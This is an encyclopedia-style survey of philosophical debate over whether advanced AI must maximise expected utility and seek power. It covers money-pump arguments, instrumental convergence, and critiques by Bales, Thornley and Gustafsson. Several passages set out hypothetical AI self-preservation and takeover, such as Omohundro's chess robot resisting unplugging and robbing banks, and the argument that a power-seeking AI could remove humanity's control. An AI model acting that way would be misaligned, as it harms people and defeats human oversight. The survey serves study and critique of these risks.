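# Academic philosophy on whether advanced AI must be coherent or power-seeking

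## What did AI safety researchers claim about coherence and power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Since the late 2000s, researchers in the field have made two general predictions about agents that would plan and act far better than people do. The coherence claim is that a sufficiently capable AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser, the idealised decision-maker of economics, because an agent that chooses in any other way wastes resources or lets others exploit it. The power claim is that such an AI will try to survive, gather resources and gain power, because power helps with almost any goal.

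Many arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity rest on one or both of these claims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both working outside academic philosophy, did the most to introduce the claims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, formulated the standard version of the power claim in 2012.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller likes exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility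 is 0.75.

The traveller now chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The lottery's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is more than Bangkok's 0.75, so an expected utility maximiser takes the lottery. The scale is arbitrary. With utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, the lottery's expected utility is 4.2 and Bangkok's is 4, so the choice stays the same.

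An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility, for some fixed assignment of utilities to outcomes. The definition doesn't limit what the agent may like, so a traveller who loved Amsterdam and hated Cardiff could be just as good a maximiser as one with the opposite preferences.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that one can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if its preferences over lotteries satisfy a short list of conditions, or axioms. In their usual modern form there are four:

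- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to an otherwise identical lottery with B in A's place.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as B for certain.

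An agent is coherent in this sense when its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem does not establish whether any actual agent, human or artificial, satisfies them. A prediction about AI also requires a reason why a capable system would end up satisfying the axioms, and the usual reason is the money-pump argument.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The simplest one works against an agent that violates transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to an item it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a trader to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then holds A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle as long as the agent's preferences stay the same.

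The agent loses by its own standards as long as it prefers having the money to not having it, whether or not A is really better than B. Philosophers were discussing money pumps like this by the 1950s as a test of whether a person's preferences are rational. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used the idea to predict what machines will be like.

### Why a capable AI would become coherent

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the kind of design that von Neumann's work in economics describes. He presented the argument to AI researchers at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in a proceedings paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and in a short talk that he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

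In the talk he defined an intelligent system loosely, as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and said it made no difference whether engineers had built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Such a system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because it benefits from an improvement for the rest of its existence. It has to be clear about its goals before it changes itself, because a careless modification could set its future self against them. When the goals conflict and need weighing, writing them down explicitly gives something like a utility function.

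Omohundro then used the money pump to explain why the system would also act on that function consistently. His example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, even if nobody sets out to cheat it. Among people and animals, he said, competition removes this kind of irrationality only where a competitor is currently exploiting it. A self-improving AI could look for weaknesses in advance and remove all those that did not take too many resources to fix. In the limit it would behave as a rational economic agent. The argument depends heavily on self-modification, so most of it would not apply to a system that never rewrites itself.

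Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave an argument that assumes less. He made it in articles on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays, and the two most relevant here were not peer reviewed. His Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* works through a series of cases in which an agent that violates an axiom follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy open to it does strictly better.

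One of them concerns independence and starts from a pattern of choice that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second requires it to be less than 0.9 times.

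Yudkowsky turned this into a pump. A coin flip will decide whether you win nothing (heads) or go on to a prize (tails), and a switch determines whether the prize is the certain million or the 90% gamble. The switch starts at the million. Before the flip you face a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to the gamble. The coin lands tails. Now the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of five, so you pay another penny to move the switch back. Had you left it alone, you would be two pennies richer. (Had the coin landed heads, you would have paid one penny for nothing.)

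He was careful to say that representing someone this way describes only their behaviour. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as a fixed budget allows will act roughly as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he refuses ever to think of such a number. Likewise, the coherence claim does not require an AI to contain a table of utilities in its code.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* applies these cases to AI. An agent that pays $150 for taxi rides that end where they began might notice the loss and change its habits, or its programmers might notice. A training process that rewards good results would also favour versions of the system that do not waste money. Yudkowsky concluded that any sufficiently strong and general optimisation process will remove losses that are easy to detect. He granted that perfect coherence takes too much computation for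 any real agent, so he predicted instead that people will not be able to name in advance any large incoherence in a highly optimised AI, because the system could also remove any incoherence simple enough for people to spot.

He also listed ways this could fail. Some incoherence might persist because it does the agent no harm. Someone might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be a better, undiscovered theory of decision. He wrote that unless one was extremely confident of the claim, it "should not be a load bearing premise" of a plan for building AI safely. Summaries of his view often omit these qualifications, and some philosophers have since argued that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility is even weaker than he acknowledged.

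### Goals that serve other goals

The claim that advanced AI would seek power relies on the distinction between a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means to something else. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro illustrated this with a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so if it maximises expected utility, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and nothing in its utility function counts against hurting anyone in the process. Extra computers and money would improve its play, which gives it reasons to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One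 Sentence* (2016), he complained that very smart adults still disputed the point about unplugging, which his nine-year-old nephew had easily understood.

Bostrom put the idea in general terms in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. He paired it with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a superintelligent machine could care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom noted that giving a machine whatever goal one likes may still be difficult in practice.

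Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this holds for many different goals and in many different circumstances. He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, and he discussed five of them. An agent with a goal that extends into the future is usually more likely to achieve it if the agent survives and keeps the same goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources also tend to help.

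Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it. He also hedged more than Omohundro, who had said in his talk that more resources help with "almost all goals". Bostrom said that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot expand easily or has rivals of similar strength. His strongest prediction was that a superintelligence with no serious competitors would acquire resources without limit, reaching out into space.

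One of his examples links the power claim to the coherence claim. Suppose an AI's goal is only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could spend more resources checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds a little less certainty than the one before, but a maximiser keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the means to check, as long as no alternative has higher expected utility. An agent satisfied with being nearly sure would stop, so the conclusion about resources depends on the agent being a maximiser.

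### From the two claims to catastrophe

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom emphasized the word "power" in these early papers. Later writers used it as a general term for survival, resources, knowledge and whatever else increases an agent's ability to achieve its goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney reconstructs the resulting argument in a preprint, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Its first premise, the power claim, is that most possible final goals give an agent reason to seek power. The second is that developers cannot be very confident, before they first release a capable agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it. Orthogonality supports that premise, because making a system more intelligent does not by itself give it good values or an aversion to power. So does the difficulty of alignment, the task of getting an AI to want what its makers want it to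 want. The last premise is that a superhuman agent that sought power would endanger everyone. It might take away humanity's control over its own future, use its power for some disastrous final goal, or kill people because they could threaten it later. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, partly because alignment may not be so hard.

Yudkowsky presented his own version of the argument to the economist Bryan Caplan as a numbered list, with orthogonality first and instrumental convergence second. Caplan accepted that AIs are "not automatically nice" but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to judge.

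Proponents argue this way because they cannot look up what a future AI will want and, if orthogonality is true, cannot infer its goals from its intelligence either. Bostrom considered three ways to predict a superintelligence's behaviour. The first is to trust that its designers gave it the goal they intended, but people worried about alignment doubt that designers can do this. The second applies if engineers copied the AI from a human brain, in which case one might expect it to inherit human motives. The third is to ask what would be useful for nearly any goal, which works even for someone who knows almost nothing about the particular agent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales gives a similar motive for studying the coherence claim, which is that it is hard to say anything with confidence about hypothetical future systems, but a simple argument seems to yield a prediction about them.

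In this scheme, the coherence claim supplies a model of how the unknown agent chooses, by maximising expected utility for some utility function. The power claim describes what maximising would lead the agent to do across all the functions it might have. Tarsney, for example, assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and leaves its final goals open, though he says he doubts Yudkowsky's argument for the assumption.

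Either claim could still be false while the other is true. An AI with gaps or inconsistencies in its preferences might find money and computers useful for most of what it wants, and a perfect expected utility maximiser might have goals that extra power does nothing to advance. Bostrom separated the claims to some degree in the paper that made instrumental convergence famous. He argued there that the threat of exploitation gives an agent no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs, because an agent that seldom meets clever bookmakers, or refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the case for catastrophe in six premises. He tried to avoid relying on utility maximisation and based the case on the hypothesis that agents able to plan strategically will have incentives to gain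 power.

Academic philosophers took up parts of this early. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). Sustained criticism came only in the 2020s, much of it in *Philosophical Studies* and in working papers from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Bales examined the coherence claim, while J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad examined the arguments about power.

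## Must an AI that avoids exploitation maximise expected utility?

Adam Bales, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, reconstructed the coherence claim as an explicit argument in a peer-reviewed paper that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2023. By "exploitable" he means open to a money pump that ends in a guaranteed loss. The argument then runs:

1. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable.
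2. Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms is exploitable.
3. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility.
4. Informativeness: knowing this helps people predict what advanced AI will do.

Bales is writing about AI systems that can do creative, scientific, economic and political work roughly as well as people. He thinks avoidance, exploitability and informativeness are all false as stated, but that a weaker version of each is defensible.

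### What the theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also implies that an agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser. But the theorem is not about trades or losses, so it does not show whether an agent loses anything by violating an axiom. Showing that it does requires a money pump for each axiom.

Bales objects that nobody has constructed a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. Then it also prefers A− to every gamble between A and C. It will swap a ticket with a 99.99% chance of A and a 0.01% chance of C for A−, and it would give up the same penny if the chance of C were a billion times smaller. The loss isn't guaranteed,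 because the agent might have got C without the swap, though the trade may look like a bad bargain. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation.

He sees no strong reason to expect AI to avoid it. Designers might build a system to reduce suffering and have it count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. That system would pay a fixed price to remove any chance of such an outcome, however small. A swindler could try to profit by promising it infinite value for £100, but giving £100 to a probable liar is probably not the system's best way to pursue infinite value.

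This gap only slightly weakens the coherence claim. Mathematicians have had models without continuity since the 1950s, and an agent that satisfies the other three axioms behaves much like a maximiser with a ranked list of utility functions, where the lower ones only break ties. Bales also seriously considers keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more basic objection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), a post on two online forums that was not peer reviewed. Thornley looked up the "coherence theorems" and found that none of them proves that any agent which cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy. AI safety writers had often cited the theorems as proof of this claim.

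Several of the theorems are variants of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result and have the same limit. Others concern beliefs. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, so it spends $1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Dutch book result shows that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but it doesn't constrain preferences.

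The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closest to showing that an agent that avoids exploitation must maximise expected utility. It says that a policy for choosing actions in response to observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what supporters of the coherence claim need to prove.

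Thornley's title annoyed many readers, and some of the replies were only about the word "theorem". One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made up a small coherence theorem in response. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If no round trip ever costs the agent money overall, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which falls far short of requiring expected utility maximisation. The critic conceded that there were no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, and that a function pricing every possible swap already presupposes completeness. The two still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated. Both accepted that a case for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone,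 because it also needs a reason to expect AI systems to have goals.

A better reply, in the LessWrong discussion of the post, accepted Thornley's definition and tried to build the missing theorem. It proposed using one money pump to establish transitivity and another to establish completeness, then applying the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that the usual pump for transitivity works only against circular preferences. Another commenter extended it to an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, the agent pays $1 to get B and $1 to get A, then accepts $1 to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again and a dollar less. Thornley accepted this extension, but made an exception for agents with a gap in their preferences between A and C. He argued that such agents can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they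 turned down earlier. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model AI.

Other commenters objected that nobody had ever held the strict view. They argued that an AI that violated the axioms only on one trivial matter would not be an expected utility maximiser but would be just as dangerous as one. Thornley replied that he was targeting only the claim that every non-maximiser follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He is right about that as a matter of logic. But the objection limits what his post shows about danger, since a departure from the axioms matters for safety only if it is large and affects choices people care about.

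### Foresight and sticking to a plan

Bales accepts that money pumps exist for agents that violate independence. Whether they work depends on how the agent plans. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent with Allais's pattern of preferences paid a penny to move a switch before a coin flip and another penny to move it back afterwards. An agent that planned ahead would work backwards from the last choice and see that if the coin landed tails, it would pay to return to the certain million, so moving the switch now would gain it nothing. It would leave the switch alone and keep its pennies, even though its preferences still violated independence.

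Foresight can fail in other cases, however. The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray (2013) gives an example in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, an older paper that went online in 2013. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, than on black alone or yellow alone. Take an agent that values a chance at $100 at $100 times the probability, but treats black as if its chance were only 1/4, and does the same for yellow. (These numbers are illustrative. Jaffray needs only some discount for unknown odds and a small bonus.) It must choose between two branches:

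- Down: it gets $1, plus $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- Up: it sees the coin first. On heads it chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black with a $2 bonus. On tails it chooses between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on yellow with a $2 bonus.

Black and yellow together make up 2/3 of the balls, and the coin gives each colour half the weight, so the chance of winning the $100 on the Down branch is exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of the two. Down is therefore worth $1 + $33.33 = $34.33 to the agent.

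If the agent goes Up and the coin lands heads, it values red at $33.33 and black with its bonus at $2 + $25 = $27, so it would take red. It would also take red after tails. An agent with foresight therefore values Up at $33.33 and goes Down. This strategy is dominated, because going Up and then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails would have paid exactly $1 more than Down, whatever the coin and the ball did.

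In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way out called resolute choice. The agent compares whole plans at the start, picks the best and carries it out. Here the best plan is to go Up, bet on black after heads and bet on yellow after tails, which is worth $2 + $33.33 = $35.33. If the coin lands heads, the agent bets on black, although it would prefer red if it faced that choice afresh. The agent avoids the dominated strategy but still violates independence, because it prefers red to black and red to yellow, yet prefers a coin flip between black and yellow to red.

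In return, the agent must let its choices depend on things that can no longer happen. Jaffray shows this by replacing the yellow bet after tails with a second black bet and making Down pay nothing. The coin no longer evens out the unknown odds, so the best plan is probably to go Up and bet on red either way. After heads, the agent has the same two options as before, but this time it picks red, though the only difference is what it would have faced had the coin landed tails.

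Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the most thorough defence of such pumps, rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. That may be a good principle of rationality, but as Thornley noted, predicting the behaviour of AI requires a different premise, that a capable system will in fact ignore the options it has already passed up. A system that does better by remembering those options has a reason not to ignore them.

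Some still doubt that an agent could be resolute. Jaffray described a decision-maker as a series of selves and asked why the later ones should cooperate with the first. Game theorists would expect each self to do what looks best when its turn comes, which leads back to foresight. Jaffray answered that the selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. Resolute choice also takes more computation, because the agent can't just work backwards through the problem one step at a time.

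Jaffray proposed a less demanding rule than full resoluteness, under which an agent refuses any move that isn't part of at least one undominated plan and uses foresight to choose among the remaining moves. An agent that follows this rule is immune to money pumps, though Jaffray constructed a case in which it still ends up with a dominated plan. So an agent can avoid money pumps without being fully resolute, and Bales may have granted too much when he accepted the money pump argument for independence.

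### Would an AI bother to avoid exploitation?

The argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that developers, market competition and eventually AI itself will push AI to become competent, and that this pressure should remove any tendency to lose money to passing traders. Bales thinks the pressure exists but will not remove the tendency completely.

He points to successful institutions that remain exploitable. Suppose a company has a board of three. Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. Boards keep using majority votes despite fierce competition between companies, presumably because such cycles rarely do harm or because voting has advantages that outweigh them. It is also unclear whether intelligence brings coherence.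 Some psychological research suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

Being unexploitable is also less useful than it seems. To exploit a flaw in an AI's preferences, someone must know about it, want to use it and have the right goods to trade. And most exploitation in real life doesn't depend on inconsistent preferences. Fraudsters lie, and skilled investors know more than the people they trade with. An AI that satisfied all four axioms would still be vulnerable to both.

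Training an AI to be coherent also takes effort that developers could use to teach it something more useful, such as how to reason about financial markets. An AI designing its own successor might not want the successor to be coherent either. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it would have to change one of them. If it made the successor prefer A to C, the successor would spend resources to trade C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

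The objection from computational difficulty is potentially the most serious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024 preprint, later published in *Philosophical Studies*), relying on a 2022 result by Modibo Camara. Camara showed that an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in polynomial time for certain simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

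Suppose an agent prefers road networks on which a salesperson can visit every town and return home within a certain budget. To know which of two networks it prefers, it has to solve the travelling salesperson problem for each, and no known method stays fast as the number of towns grows. With 20 towns, there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips.

An agent with a utility function like this can maximise it approximately, but its choices will then sometimes violate the axioms. If it insists on satisfying the axioms, the results may not be even approximately good by its original utility function. Coherence can therefore sometimes make an agent worse at getting what it wants, so work on making AI more capable could make it less coherent, which is the opposite of what the coherence claim predicts.

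The result applies to exact maximisation, though, and Yudkowsky had granted that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. Bales doesn't think the problem is decisive either, because a system can simplify its picture of the world until maximising becomes feasible, or use a shortcut that approximates maximising. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still presents coherence theorems as one answer to why agents might maximise expected utility, but calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

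Bales still accepts that pressure to be competent will probably push AI towards agents that can't be exploited, above all in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to take advantage of it. Grace (2021) had defended a claim of similar strength in the web article *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This claim about direction is much more plausible than the original premise, but it doesn't establish how close a given system will get to maximising expected utility.

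### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose that advanced AI did behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser. Bales's most damaging objection is that this alone would tell us nothing about what it will do. He writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(*a*) = Σₛ Cr(*s*) × U(*sₐ*),

where *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual one, and U(*sₐ*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. To predict a choice, one has to know both Cr and U. To explain a choice that the agent has already made, one can pick whatever functions fit.

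An agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time, looks like a textbook victim of a money pump, but it can still be maximising utility if outcomes include the time at which it has each item. Suppose its utility function gives one point for having a banana after the first trade, one for a carrot after the second and one for an apple after the third, subtracts 0.01 for each penny paid, and counts nothing else. Making all three trades scores 2.97. Any other course of action misses at least one of the three items and so scores at most 2.

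The same trick works for any behaviour, since one can assign positive utility to the actions the agent performs and zero to all others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, crediting earlier forum posts by Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, point out that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a maximiser.

Whether the agent lost anything also depends on how outcomes are defined. If its utilities depend on time, it bought three things it wanted for a penny each. This bears on an objection to Thornley, who had described an agent with incomplete preferences that avoids money pumps by remembering what it has turned down. Critics replied that decision theory deals only with outward behaviour, and that this agent may behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley answered with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is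 making a mistake, which it might correct, if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Anyone who uses a coherence argument to predict that agents will correct such mistakes therefore needs some prior view of what the agent cares about. Once that is settled, an observer can also see gaps in the agent's preferences from its behaviour.

Thornley's answer seems right, and it raises a problem for the coherence claim. If outcomes can include any detail of what the agent did and when, the claim is true of everything, so it can't be used to predict behaviour. If some details are excluded, the claim can be used to make predictions, but an agent may violate the axioms without doing anything stupid.

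One way to restore content is to assume that the agent cares only about how things end up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a LessWrong post by johnswentworth (2024), does this for a world in which each action leads to exactly one next state and the agent's values concern only the state at a final time. The fruit trader then can't justify its trades by their timing, since it ends with the apple it started with and three fewer pennies. It could still count as a maximiser if it wanted to be rid of its pennies, so one also has to assume that it likes money or at least doesn't mind having it. The restriction to final states also excludes agents that care about how they reach a result, such as one that wants never to lie.

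Economists get testable predictions by limiting the choices an agent faces. If an agent repeatedly picks bundles of goods from fixed budgets, some patterns of choice fit no utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes to evaluate AI models on this basis.

Neither method determines what a future AI will want. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can't rule out strange final goals, such as wanting bananas at one moment and carrots at the next, on the ground that the agent is intelligent. Bales suggests two other ways to narrow down an AI's likely goals. If future AI descends from current techniques, studying those techniques might show what kinds of goals they produce. Or one could argue that capable systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions, perhaps because simple ones take less computation to maximise. The agent's beliefs need limits too, since almost any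 act makes sense given sufficiently odd beliefs.

With constraints like these, learning that an AI maximises expected utility would rule out some behaviour. But much of the prediction would then come from the constraints, and the coherence claim was attractive because it seemed to need so few assumptions. Developers can't yet supply the missing knowledge. *Math for AI safety* notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, builds in an explicit objective, but it describes a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training as a future advance. Bales recommends treating expected utility as one model among several, alongside game theory and looser ideas of what it is to pursue a goal. He suspects that in some cases finding out which goals an AI is likely to develop will matter more than settling whether it maximises expected utility.

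## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid being exploited?

Most of the money-pump case for expected utility depends on completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson defends all four axioms, but Thornley points out that his arguments for the other three assume completeness. If a capable agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything, Gustafsson's case for the other axioms is weaker too.

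### Gaps and indifference

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may have a gap in its preferences. The usual way to tell is to improve one option slightly. Thornley gives two examples in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. If two pots each hold ten dollar bills and someone adds an eleventh to one, an agent that likes money will take that pot, so it was indifferent before. But a person torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If so, they have a gap.

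Gaps like this also occur in larger decisions. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2016) discusses someone who is comparing a career in law with one as a clarinettist and doesn't want to judge that either is at least as good as the other.

No utility function can represent preferences with such gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell show why in *Why Not Subagents?*, a LessWrong post. In their example, an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for pepperoni.

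Gustafsson argues that a finite mind could have complete preferences even though there are endlessly many pairs of options to rank. He takes a preference to be only a disposition to rank two options if one compared them. An agent could therefore have complete preferences if it had a procedure for working them out, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

### The pump

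The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. It starts with A and knows which offers are coming. A trader offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It now has its egg back but is a dollar poorer than if it had refused both offers.

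The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997. It is weaker than the pump against circular preferences, in which the agent wants every swap, because here the agent's preferences only permit the loss. An agent that tossed a coin to settle each offer would lose the dollar one time in four. The trader also risks making an unwanted deal, because an agent that accepts the first offer and refuses the second has simply exchanged an egg for an album. Gustafsson calls pumps of this kind non-forcing and agrees that they are poor ways to exploit anyone, so his case for completeness uses a longer pump in which the agent has to pay.

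### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson begins by arguing that the agent should refuse the first swap. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, so an agent that accepts both swaps has made a mistake. If its beliefs and preferences are in order, the mistake must be in one of its choices. He thinks it can't be the second, because by then A is out of reach and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. This step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which makes options that are no longer available irrelevant. So the mistake was the first swap. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do afterwards, so the first swap is irrational even for an agent that would have refused the second.

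The result is a rule of precaution. An agent shouldn't give up X for a choice between Y and a worse version of X, unless it prefers Y to X. By following this rule, the agent keeps A and escapes Chang's pump. But Gustafsson then constructs a pump that works because the agent is cautious. With dollar amounts added for illustration, the trader makes up to four offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one:

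1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for nothing. Suppose that small sums don't close the gap between egg and album, and that the agent works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might choose either. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave it with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, or with the egg, which it doesn't prefer to the album. Under Precaution, it takes the album. So at offer 2 it is choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and it might choose either. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1, or with the album, which it doesn't prefer to the egg minus $1, so it pays the dollar.

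Given Gustafsson's principles, this agent has no rational way to avoid the loss. He lists ten assumptions behind the argument. One is that if an agent still has no preference between two options when one is made slightly worse, it also has none when the other is made slightly worse instead. Another is that preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, however unlikely, are irrational in every situation. This second assumption is reasonable for a theory of rationality, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on luck. But, as Bales argued, predicting how an AI will behave requires knowing how often it will meet traders like this one.

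Gustafsson's argument depends most on separability. Separability is his reason for thinking that the agent might pay a dollar for the album at offer 4, when it could have had the album for nothing at offer 3. It is also why the agent might pay $2 at offer 2 after refusing to pay $1.

### Remembering refused options

Thornley replies that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, if the agent swaps A for B, it has turned down A. When the trader then offers A−, the policy rules it out because A− is worse than A, so the agent keeps B. If the agent refuses the first swap, it keeps A, so it doesn't end up with A− in either case.

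The policy also defeats the longer pump. An agent that refuses to pay $1 will not pay $2 afterwards. At offer 3 it may take the album. If it refuses, the policy bars it from accepting the album minus $1 at offer 4, so it keeps the egg. The agent can see from the start that refusing offer 1 will leave it with either the egg or the album at no cost. It prefers the egg to the egg minus $1, and it doesn't prefer the egg minus $1 to the album, so it has no reason to buy off the trader.

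Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gives up A to choose between B and C. The policy could hurt it only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and making it take C, which is worse than B. But then both options are worse than A, so an agent that saw this coming would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards. If it doesn't know which trades are coming, Thornley blames any loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

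Gustafsson considers a closely related reply, in which the agent is certain that it will break the later tie in favour of B. He answers that such a rule conflicts with separability. Once A is gone, it is a sunk cost, and he finds it hard to see why the agent should still care about it. Later in the book he defends separability against its critics.

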